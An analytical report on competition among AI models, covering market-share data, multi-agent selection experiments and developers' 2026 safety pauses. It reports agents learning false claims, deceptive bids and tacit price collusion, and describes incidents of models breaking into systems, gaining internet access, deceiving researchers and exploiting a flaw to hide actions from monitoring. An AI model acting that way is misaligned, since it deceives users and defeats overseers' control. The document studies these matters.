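OpenRouter's totals for late 2026 don't include spending, but prices allow a rough comparison. According to DonanımHaber, DeepSeek's leading model cost about 0.94 cents per million input tokens after discounts for stored text, and 65 cents per million output tokens. At those prices, customers paid about $1.6 million for the 100 trillion tokens it processed in the last week of November, if 1 percent were output. Claude Opus 5.5 processed 6.55 trillion tokens that week and would have earned as much at an average of 24 cents per million, 6 percent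 of the $4 list price for input reported by Dong-A Ilbo. Opus 5.5 also gets discounts for stored text, but they would have to be extreme for it to have earned less than the DeepSeek model.

The same arithmetic suggests that Anthropic's income from OpenRouter has grown even though its share of tokens has shrunk. All of Anthropic's models together earned $2.70 million in that week of September 2025. Opus 5.5 alone would bring in more than that if customers paid an average of more than 41 cents per million tokens, about a tenth of the list price. American suppliers as a group are certainly processing more tokens than before. Their three models in the top nine handled 19.2 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, compared with 7.18 trillion for all the models on OpenRouter a year earlier.

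DeepSeek does not collect all of the money that customers spend on its model. More than 40 companies host it on OpenRouter, and those that run the published parameters on their own chips can keep what they charge. Open-weight models are therefore unusually fit in the sense that they are widely copied, but their developers may have less to spend on the next model. Chinese developers do not seem to be selling at a loss, though. A UBS survey cited by Yicai Global found gross profit margins of mostly 20 to 40 percent, but gross margins normally exclude the cost of research, including training new models.

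Efficiency concerns the resources a system uses, so a low price is not quite the same thing. Nagle and Yue think open-weight models are cheap mainly because many hosts compete to run them, while a closed model's owner can charge a large markup. Closed suppliers don't publish what their models cost to run, so outsiders can't fully check this. If they are right, some expensive models are about as cheap to run as their rivals, and their owners could cut prices if they began to lose customers they value. Dong-A Ilbo reports that American companies have begun to release more low-priced models in response.

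### Why the measures pick different winners

One model can lead a market in tokens while another leads in revenue, without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a cheap model costs 20 cents per million tokens and uses 3 million tokens per attempt, while a premium model costs $4 per million and uses half a million. An attempt costs 60 cents with the cheap model and $2 with the premium one. On routine tasks, the cheap model succeeds 90 percent of the time and the premium model 95 percent. On hard tasks, the rates are 10 and 60 percent.

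For a routine task, the cheap model costs 67 cents per success and the premium model $2.11. For a hard task, the cheap model costs $6.00 and the premium model $3.33. Customers who know this will send routine work to one and hard work to the other. If they need 900 routine tasks and 300 hard ones, the market looks like this:

| Measure | Cheap model | Premium model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3,000 million (92%) | 250 million (8%) |
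| Finished tasks | 900 (75%) | 300 (25%) |
| Revenue | $600 (37.5%) | $1,000 (62.5%) |

Each model is more efficient than the other at the work it does. The cheap model's share of tokens is so high partly because it uses many tokens per attempt. If its developer halved that number, the model would become more efficient, but its share of tokens would fall from 92 to 86 percent. Token share is therefore a doubtful measure of which model is winning, and it becomes less reliable as agents reread more stored text.

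Cost per finished task is the closest of these measures to efficiency but also the hardest to observe. OpenRouter records how many tokens a request used but not whether the answer was good. Tests like those of Erol and colleagues can provide some of the missing information. In those tests, the model with the higher price per token sometimes cost less per task.

Revenue reflects quality that benchmarks miss, but it also reflects habit, long contracts and a well-known name. Anthropic keeps more than 60 percent of spending on a gateway where switching is easy, so habit is a less likely explanation there than it would be for a company's central accounting system. Habit is still possible, because the software that developers build around a model can be hard to change even when switching the connection is easy.

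Revenue probably matters more than tokens in determining which systems gain influence, because it pays for chips, researchers and the next model. But if a model's traits affect people, the number of decisions it makes also matters. By that measure, a model that handles a thousand cheap customer complaints may matter more than one that writes a single expensive program.

### How much of the market these platforms cover

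Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled only 0.3 to 1.06 percent of the market in 2025, depending on the measure. Azure's AI service processed about as many tokens in the second quarter of that year as OpenRouter did in the whole year. Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's figures exclude everything customers buy directly from a model's developer or through a cloud company, models they run on their own machines, and consumer products such as ChatGPT.

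OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Many are young companies that build apps, and by late 2025 nearly half of the platform's traffic was programming. People choose it because they want to compare models or switch between them. A company that is content with Claude can sign a contract with Anthropic and never appear in the data. Nagle and Yue reasoned in 2025 that if even OpenRouter's customers mostly chose closed models, other customers would choose them more often still.

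The same reasoning makes the 2026 figures weaker evidence about the whole market. A shift towards cheap models should appear first among customers already shopping around, and some of it may come from price-sensitive newcomers, since traffic on OpenRouter grew 29-fold in the year to late November. The figures also leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, which tends to understate the shift, and there is no good estimate of how many companies do this. But a large firm with a contract, a security review and a system tuned to one model will usually take longer to switch than a startup on OpenRouter, so displacement among large firms is probably slower than an advantage of 0.14 a month implies.

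## Experiments with competing AI agents

Figures from OpenRouter and Vercel show which models customers choose, but rarely why, because prices, quality and habits all change at once. Researchers can separate some of these causes by building small markets of AI agents and setting the rules.

### Paying for accuracy or charging for tokens

Pilgrim and colleagues built markets of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and earned 100 units of play money for submitting any answer. In the accuracy market, agents were fined 500 units for a wrong answer but could write any amount for free. In the token market, they paid 1 unit for each token they wrote but nothing for wrong answers.

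Each agent began with 1,000 units and went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. A program then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a replacement agent. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts knew the payment rules. The agents had no memory and never learned whether their answers were right, so none could plan to exploit the market.

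The researchers ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral version with no payments or bankruptcies, in which the program removed two random agents each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. The table shows the averages for the first and last rounds. Its last column divides tokens by accuracy.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Tokens per correct answer |
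|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | about 840 → 470 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | about 840 → 1,600 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | about 820 → 570 |

Each market selected for what it priced. The token market's agents used half as many tokens per answer but almost twice as many per correct answer, so they were not efficient by the measure Erol and colleagues use, the cost of a correct answer. The accuracy market did not charge for tokens, yet it nearly halved the number needed for a correct answer.

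In the neutral runs, which had no selection, accuracy rose by 29 points. With only ten runs, this could be chance. But Claude may tend to write longer and more careful instructions whenever it rewrites a prompt, which would raise accuracy whatever the market rewarded. If so, rewriting alone could have produced about half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market. Selection still seems to have contributed, because final accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral runs. In the token market, selection lowered accuracy even though rewriting, if it had any effect, raised it.

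Accuracy fell in the token market because this model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, which uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was about as strong in the neutral runs, so it comes from the model and not from the market. Surviving prompts in the accuracy market included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market included "Silence is mandatory".

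Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers already knew about this link. A company that cuts costs in a real product may not know which other qualities depend on what it cuts.

The payment rules also explain why the two markets ended so differently. At the start, an average agent lost about 215 units a round in the accuracy market and 209 in the token market, so it would go bankrupt in the fifth round in either market. An agent broke even at 80 percent accuracy in the accuracy market and at 100 tokens per answer in the token market. By the last round, the average agent was making 70 units a round in the accuracy market but still losing 60 in the token market, so selection there had not finished.

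Displacement went furthest in the token market. In eight of its ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from just one of the original 20. In the accuracy market, descendants of about five original agents survived on average, compared with about seven in the neutral runs. Chance could therefore explain much of the loss of lineages in the accuracy market.

### An earlier experiment without a control

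Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied selection among agents that knew the rules. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor decides how much of its wealth to give to another agent, which receives twice that amount. All the agents get rich if they all give, but each does better in the short run by giving nothing and accepting what others give. Donors could see how the recipient had recently treated others. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

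According to the standard theory of such games, it can pay to give only to agents with a good record. If a gift costs the donor c and is worth b to the recipient, and a donor knows the recipient's record with probability q, this strategy holds out against agents that never give when

$$q\,b > c$$

Here b is twice c, so donors need to know the record more than half the time. But agents that give to everyone do as well as careful givers while nobody is cheating, so they can become common by chance. Agents that never give can then do well again.

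The results depended on the model. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative and developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish agents that didn't give. Societies of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little, and GPT-4o agents became less trusting. Even societies built on the same model varied from run to run. The same rule for survival can therefore favour generosity in one population and suspicion in another. But each society used only one model, so the experiment doesn't show which model's agents would win if they competed with each other.

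It also doesn't show how much selection contributed. Claude might write more generous strategies each time it reads someone else's advice, regardless of which agents survive. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they could not rule this out. The neutral runs in the arithmetic experiment address this problem, and hiding the rules prevents agents from planning for their own survival. But agents that know nothing about their market can't negotiate, deceive or form alliances in response to it, as agents in real businesses could.

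### Winning an audience

In many markets, a seller can earn money by persuading people, whether or not the product is good. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to persuade. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the simulated people preferred. In a second form of training, the model also learned to predict what they said about each version.

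The trained models then competed against their untrained versions, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims. The table gives results for the second form of training.

| Model and task | Contests won by trained model | Messages with false claims, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
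| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to be truthful. In one example, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts also became more common in both models.

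The relative increases sound larger than the absolute ones. Qwen's false social media posts rose by 189 percent, but from a low starting rate. Llama's false sales claims rose by 14 percent, or about one more misleading pitch in every 300. The paper's abstract reports that 14 percent rise alongside a 6.3 percent gain in sales, but the two figures come from different forms of training.

The extra false claims are also too rare to explain the extra wins. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won, Llama's success rate in sales would have risen by only about 0.3 points, but it actually rose by 5.9. Most of the gain must have come from messages that GPT-4o did not label as misleading. False claims therefore seem to be a side effect of training for persuasion rather than the reason it worked, just as inaccuracy was a side effect of saving tokens. Because the comparison is with untrained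 models, some of the increase could come from training on a model's own messages, regardless of which ones the audience preferred.

The persuasive gains also appeared with real people. El and Zou showed pairs of sales pitches to people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly the rate in the simulation.

### Winning contracts by misstating abilities

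Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, tested agents that bid for contracts. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents competed for a job, each with a private description of its true abilities, costs and timetable. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner from the bids alone. As an auditor, it also compared the bids with the private descriptions. After a bidding session, an agent reviewed the session and rewrote its own instructions once.

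In the version where the instructions didn't mention whether deception was allowed, the six models won between 2 and 10 percent of contracts. After this one revision, they won between 20 and 48 percent. GPT-5, for example, went from 6 to 48 percent, although its abilities, as described in the scenarios, had not changed.

It is less clear how much of this came from deception, because the agents had been deceptive from the start. The six models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of sessions before any revision, and in 90 to 98 percent afterwards. They did make false claims in more of their turns after revision, with GPT-5's share rising from 64 to 78 percent. But the revised agents had also seen what their rival offered, which could have helped them write better bids in other ways.

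The researchers also told some agents to revise their instructions with honesty in mind. These agents could also win, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract. Ying and colleagues conclude that honesty works but takes more rhetorical effort. However, they counted more than five distinct false claims per session from the honesty-guided Gemini and Kimi agents, compared with fewer than four from agents that revised freely. Because the honesty-guided agents still made false claims, the experiment doesn't show how well an honest agent would do.

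Deceptive strategies transferred well to new situations. When agents applied a strategy from one scenario to nine others, Qwen won all nine with a deception-guided strategy and about six with an honesty-guided one. This is plausible because a bidder can exaggerate in any industry but has to fit an honest bid to the specific job.

The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which normally means that once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. A single revision by individual agents can't establish that. The client also never saw the finished work. A real client who hired an unqualified bidder might demand a refund and warn others, much as donors refused to give to selfish agents. The experiment is most relevant to markets where customers rarely buy twice or can't judge what they bought.

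### When agents stop competing on price

Competition can also weaken because rivals learn to avoid it. Suppose two sellers with no production costs each sell 12 units, minus 2 for every dollar of their own price, plus 1 for every dollar of their rival's price. If both charge $4, each earns $32, and neither can earn more by changing its price alone. If both charge $6, each earns $36. But a seller that cuts its price from $6 to $4.50 would earn $40.50, while its rival would earn only $27. The higher price lasts only if each seller expects undercutting to eventually cost it more than it gains.

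In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had two AI agents set prices in a market of this kind. Each agent saw its own costs, sales and profit, but only its rival's price. After a series of markets, another AI model read the records and rewrote the general advice that both agents shared. Tian told this model not to use the advice to pass secret signals.

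The agents charged more than the competitive price even before they had advice. After three rounds of rewriting, their total profit had not changed significantly, but their prices were steadier and each agent's profit was closer to what it would get if a single monopolist controlled both products (p = 0.03). The advice was to keep a stable price difference and avoid identical prices, and it also worked in markets with different customers. Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate, so laws against explicit agreements might not cover what they did.

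Tian gave both agents the same advice. Real competitors would not normally share advice, but they might do so indirectly if they bought pricing software from the same company or used the same model.

Coordinated prices can slow the displacement of less efficient firms, as market power does among ordinary firms. If an efficient firm's pricing agent keeps a stable gap between its price and a rival's, lower costs raise the firm's profit but win it few new customers. The less efficient rival also benefits from the high prices, so it stays in business longer.

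### An auction that selects useful specialists

Market rules can also select agents that do their jobs well. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), by Qi, Su and colleagues, agents bid to perform the next step of a task. Each agent has a fixed bid and two prompts, one for deciding when to offer to act and one for doing the work. At each step, the highest bidder among the agents that offer to act pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent to act gets the reward for the finished task.

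Suppose a planner, a solver and a checker work on a mathematics problem that pays 10 for a correct answer. The planner's bid goes to the operator because no agent acted before it.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 5 from the solver | 3 |
| Solver | 5 | 8 from the checker | 3 |
| Checker | 8 | 10 for the correct answer | 2 |

If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 8. A checker that keeps accepting bad solutions goes bankrupt, and solvers that produce them eventually stop getting paid. Rewarding the final answer therefore also rewards good work at earlier steps. Agents also pay rent, so those that never do anything useful run out of money. The system makes altered copies of the richest agents and corrected versions of those that fail.

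A new agent bids slightly more than the highest existing bidder, so it wins its first auction and gets a trial. Qi and colleagues prove that this pushes bids towards the true value of acting. Let V be the average amount that the best available agent can earn in some situation, including what the next agent pays it, and let ε be the most by which a newcomer can outbid the others. Then in the long run the highest surviving bid β satisfies

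$$V - \varepsilon \le \beta \le V$$

An agent that bids more than it earns on average eventually goes bankrupt, which limits how high surviving bids can be. If the highest bid is well below V, a good newcomer can outbid everyone and still make a profit, so sooner or later one takes over. If V is 9 and ε is 0.5, for example, the highest surviving bid ends up between 8.5 and 9.

The proof assumes that the same situation keeps arising, that its average payoffs stay the same, and that the system always has some chance of producing a nearly ideal agent. Rapid progress would violate the second assumption, because V would change every time a better agent appeared elsewhere in the chain. The theorem also gives no time limit. "Value" here means whatever the market pays, so if the operator paid for any answer, as in the token market, bids would reflect the value of producing any answer. A group of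 colluding agents can also survive indefinitely if it breaks even in its dealings with everyone else.

The auction produced good but uneven results in tests. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a population of agents running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B improved from 15.9 percent to 57.0 percent in its best run. The average across runs was 43.9 percent, lower than the 51.9 percent scored by a single agent with the same model and no limits on its role. On financial research questions, the populations averaged 52.5 percent and a single agent scored 45.0 percent.

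Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed on the financial questions. The average fell only to 48.0 percent without auctions, but to 33.5 percent without altered copies of successful agents and to 26.0 percent without corrected versions of failed ones. Most of the improvement seems to have come from replacing agents, and less from the auctions.

Specialist agents competed successfully with a generalist on the financial questions. Each specialist had only one tool, such as a web search or a database of company filings. When the researchers added a generalist with all the tools, it multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single agent, while some types of specialist grew to between five and eight agents. The generalist's prompt had accumulated broad instructions for many jobs, while each specialist's prompt had become precise about one. However, all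 the agents ran on the same model, so the result is little evidence of whether a more capable general model would displace specialised ones.

### How much an early lead is worth

*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi et al., 2026) simulates a market in which users switch between models. Ten simulated users asked factual questions, mostly choosing models that had answered them correctly before but occasionally trying others. Six models competed for 100 steps, and then a seventh joined for another 100. In one simulation the newcomer was Qwen3, the best of the seven on the same questions. In the other it was DeepSeek V3.2, which was about average. The table compares the models' shares of questions during the second 100 steps.

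| Model | Test score | Share when Qwen3 joined late | Share when DeepSeek joined late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 60 | 36.0% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43 | 29.4% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 28 | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28 | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| Other three models | 14–19 | 17.4% | 9.8% |

Qwen3 received 51.6 percent of questions in its first 100 steps when it started with the other models, but only 36.0 percent when it arrived late. Part of the difference is the time users needed to discover it. Kimi, which had the largest share before Qwen3 arrived, kept its share at 29.4 percent, so Qwen3 took its share mostly from weaker models.

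Kim and colleagues conclude from the DeepSeek simulation that a newcomer to a highly concentrated market struggles to win the share its quality deserves. Their figures offer little support for this, since DeepSeek's share was 12.0 percent when it joined late and 11.6 percent over the same period when it was there from the start. The early lead mattered for the best model but not for the average one.

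The paper also compares each model's share with a "fair share" proportional to its test score, which would be 28.9 percent for Qwen3. But if customers want correct answers and all models cost the same, they should send every question to the best one. Qwen3's share of 57.8 percent could mean that users were finding the better model, rather than that the market had unfairly favoured it.

Luck also played a part. DeepSeek and Llama had nearly identical test scores, yet in the first 100 steps, before Qwen3 arrived, DeepSeek received 21.0 percent of questions and Llama 14.4 percent. A user who happens to get a few good answers from one model will return to it and learn less about the others. With only ten users, this luck can change a model's total share considerably. The simulated users also learned immediately whether each answer was correct, which real users often don't.

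### What small markets can and cannot show

The arithmetic experiment is good evidence that selection can change what AI agents do even when no agent has goals of its own or knows that it is competing. This partly addresses the complaint that arguments about the evolution of AI are too abstract. But a program copied the agents, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether AI systems could reproduce without permission.

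We also can't use such experiments to predict how fast displacement will happen in real markets, because the researchers choose the speed. If agents in the token market had started with 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the average agent would have had enough to last 47 rounds. The experiment would have ended after 25, with few bankruptcies and little selection. A company with rich investors is in a similar position, and we can't learn from a simulation how long they will keep funding it.

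Buyers in these simulated markets don't learn from their mistakes as real buyers can. A customer who found that nine out of ten answers were wrong would stop paying, and a government might punish a company for false advertising. The results are most likely to carry over to real markets where mistakes stay hidden for a long time, and less likely to where customers can test the product, as programmers can by running code.

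Using AI models as judges adds another difficulty. In the contract experiment, GPT-4o decided both who won and who lied. If it has blind spots, agents could learn to exploit them without becoming more persuasive to people. Ying and colleagues found that GPT-4o's judgments agreed closely with human ones, and the sales experiment tested its results directly on people, but most of the other findings have no such check.

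The experiments are also much shorter than the contests they represent. Twenty-five rounds are too few to include the rare failures that would let a robust system overtake an efficient one, and a single revision is too short for a bidder to develop a bad reputation.

Most importantly, the underlying models hardly improve during the experiments, while models outside them keep improving. The link between token use and accuracy is specific to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and this kind of arithmetic. A later model might multiply five-digit numbers correctly without writing out any working, and charging for tokens would then no longer select for wrong answers. Faster progress could therefore remove some of the harmful side effects of competition before selection had much time to act. It could also create new ones, since a more capable agent can write a more convincing false bid.

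## Evidence from AI developers: whether safety spending costs them their position

Researchers decided what the agents in the experiments had to pay for, but AI developers decide for themselves how much to spend on safety. They can hire people to look for dangerous behaviour, run safety tests on models using chips that could otherwise serve customers, train a model to refuse requests that people would pay for, or hold back a finished model. Carlsmith set these costs aside when he imagined a world with no alignment tax.

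A common argument is that competition prevents developers from spending on safety for long. If customers won't pay extra for safety, a developer that spends on it is less efficient than one that doesn't, so either it stops spending or its rivals displace it. If this is right, developers should weaken their safety policies, and any that don't should lose customers, investors or their place among the leaders. In 2026 Anthropic weakened its policy, and later both Anthropic and OpenAI held back models and training runs, so there is now some evidence on both predictions.

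### Who can afford the tax

Millidge wrote in 2023 that companies in an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, can pay an alignment tax, the extra cost of making AI safe, but companies in a perfectly competitive market cannot. Suppose every AI company can finish a task for $1, including the return its investors need, and competition has pushed the price down to $1. A company that spends another 10 cents per task on safety must sell at a loss or charge more than its rivals. If only three companies can do the task and the price is $2, the same 10 cents cuts its profit per task from $1 to 90 cents. The company survives, but it has less to reinvest, so it may still slowly lose market share.

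The makers of the most capable models resemble the three companies, because customers pay them several times as much per token as they pay for open-weight models. The 40 or more companies that host the same DeepSeek model are closer to perfect competition. Millidge expected AI systems to multiply and specialise until selection gradually removed their built-in safety measures. If he is right, the behaviour of today's leading developers is a poor guide to that later market.

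### A promise withdrawn

Anthropic used to promise that it would stop training more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that promise. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from the best-equipped thieves is now partly a recommendation to the industry.

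In the policy, Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is close to the alignment-tax argument. An Anthropic executive said more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

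Anthropic still commits to delaying in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic must delay until its own measures match theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race against a rival with weak safety measures, where a pause would set a developer back the most and where, according to the alignment-tax argument, a developer won't pause.

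So competition clearly affected what Anthropic was willing to promise, but the evidence that it reduced what Anthropic actually did is weaker. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any of its existing protections. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes, in which one developer pauses and reckless ones pull ahead, had not yet arisen. Anthropic was responding to a loss it expected, so this was not selection in the sense of one developer displacing another.

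People disagree about how binding the old promise was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change points out that the policy always allowed revisions if other developers made no similar commitments, but accepts that Anthropic had given people a different impression. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word and would from then on do nothing for safety that interfered much with its business plans. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

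### The pauses of 2026

In July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

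OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that, in internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Dario Amodei said in October that Anthropic had delayed its Mythos model by four months earlier in the year for safety. On 30 November he announced that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would start at least six weeks late for the company's next model, in January instead of November. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company was moving well over 100 technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, and had fixed more than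 18,000 security issues. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some finished models until it could detect misuse better.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago, so by that measure, a six-week delay now loses as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then. But smaller research projects continue during the delay, so Anthropic will lose less than six weeks of progress.

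The forecast that Anthropic would make no significant sacrifice therefore looks too pessimistic, although outsiders can't check how much it gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue.

### What the pauses cost

The table shows what each developer held back and what it did or gained afterwards.

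| When (2026) | What the developer held back | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic held back Mythos | Anthropic still received most of the spending on Vercel's gateway |
| August | OpenAI paused frontier training | OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September |
| September | OpenAI paused training again and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
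| November | Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run | Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement |

OpenAI's customers got a better flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, two to seven weeks after the planned release of 6.1, depending on when in October OpenAI would have launched it. In the meantime, the company sold GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of its predecessor. OpenAI found that Terra matched GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI also claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's best Fable model on multistep professional work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Both benchmark results are OpenAI's own, but a developer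 in serious decline would have trouble raising money at that valuation.

The Mythos delay is a better test, because Anthropic seems to have acted alone. Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. OpenAI led Epoch AI's ranking for most of that period, so Anthropic may have given up first place in public. Yet it kept its share of spending on Vercel's gateway, where customers can switch easily. A developer can apparently fall in the rankings for a few months without losing much revenue.

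American models lost share of tokens on OpenRouter in the autumn, but that trend began long before the pauses, and cheap Chinese models are a better explanation. Anthropic could not have lost customers over its latest delay by December. A model that starts pretraining in January will reach customers later in 2027, and they could not leave over its lateness before then.

The rise in Anthropic's share price is weak evidence that investors reward safety. Anthropic had listed its shares only 11 days earlier, and its valuation had already swung from $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI was adding the stock to its widely followed indexes that same day, which forced index funds to buy it. Investors could also have known about the delay already, because Anthropic's prospectus,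 filed on 26 October, disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures might slow the company's progress relative to competitors.

Investors could react very differently to a pause forced by a failed safety test. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* describes a hypothetical case in which researchers find a new model unsafe and Anthropic has to hold it back while a rival is two months behind. Its guess is that the company would lose perhaps $2 billion of its valuation a day, or $84 billion over six weeks. The events of 2026 don't test this guess, because Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the November delay.

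### Why the cost may have been unusually low

Demand for AI was growing so fast that a developer could lose market share and still prosper. In a market that has stopped growing, if a developer lost a fifth of its share because of a late release, its sales would also fall by a fifth, and the managers who had argued for caution might lose their jobs.

Several rivals also had problems within a few months. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, mostly during tests of hacking ability. When OpenAI and Anthropic each lose several weeks, neither falls far behind the other. But the two companies paused at different times, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September while OpenAI was dealing with its second incident.

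The incidents probably also made some kinds of safety more valuable to customers. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what work it had done. A company that gives an agent access to its accounts would consider both problems defects, and cancelling a defective product is ordinary quality control.

Customers have much less reason to pay for protections that mainly benefit other people. A law firm gains almost nothing if its AI supplier makes it harder for a foreign government to steal model weights, or if the model refuses to help someone else build a biological weapon. Anthropic's six-week delay is stronger evidence against the alignment-tax argument than OpenAI's cancellation, because much of the work done during the delay was of this kind. But Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record,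 and few developers could afford a similar delay.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also reward safety directly, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Thousands of people have applied to Anthropic, many of them because of one of its safety practices. He asks those who accept a job to tell the companies they turn down that this was the reason. He finds that after a few do, those companies take much more interest in the practice. If skilled researchers are scarce, a safety measure that attracts them could pay for itself.

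*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, gives reasons to doubt how far this goes. He suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired. He also objects that Anthropic draws other companies into a faster capability race as well as a safety race, and that its idea of "the top" is still far from adequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, though he thinks it also gives Anthropic more influence over safety.

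### Changing the terms of competition

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want rules that apply to their rivals too. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

In a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 AI workers asked the United States to help pace AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to coverage collected by The AI Daily Brief (2026). The letter isn't binding, but it could still affect competition if its signatories refuse to work for developers that oppose pacing, since careless developers would then find it harder to hire.

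Anthropic and several other leading companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House, promising to police themselves. A careless company can sign as easily as a careful one, so an accord without inspections favours companies that look responsible. Amodei hopes that embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees, will show which companies are careful. In a pilot review, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, showed that such access can be useful by finding a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this by late October. Evaluators also don't yet get the full access that developers promised, according to thezvi, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

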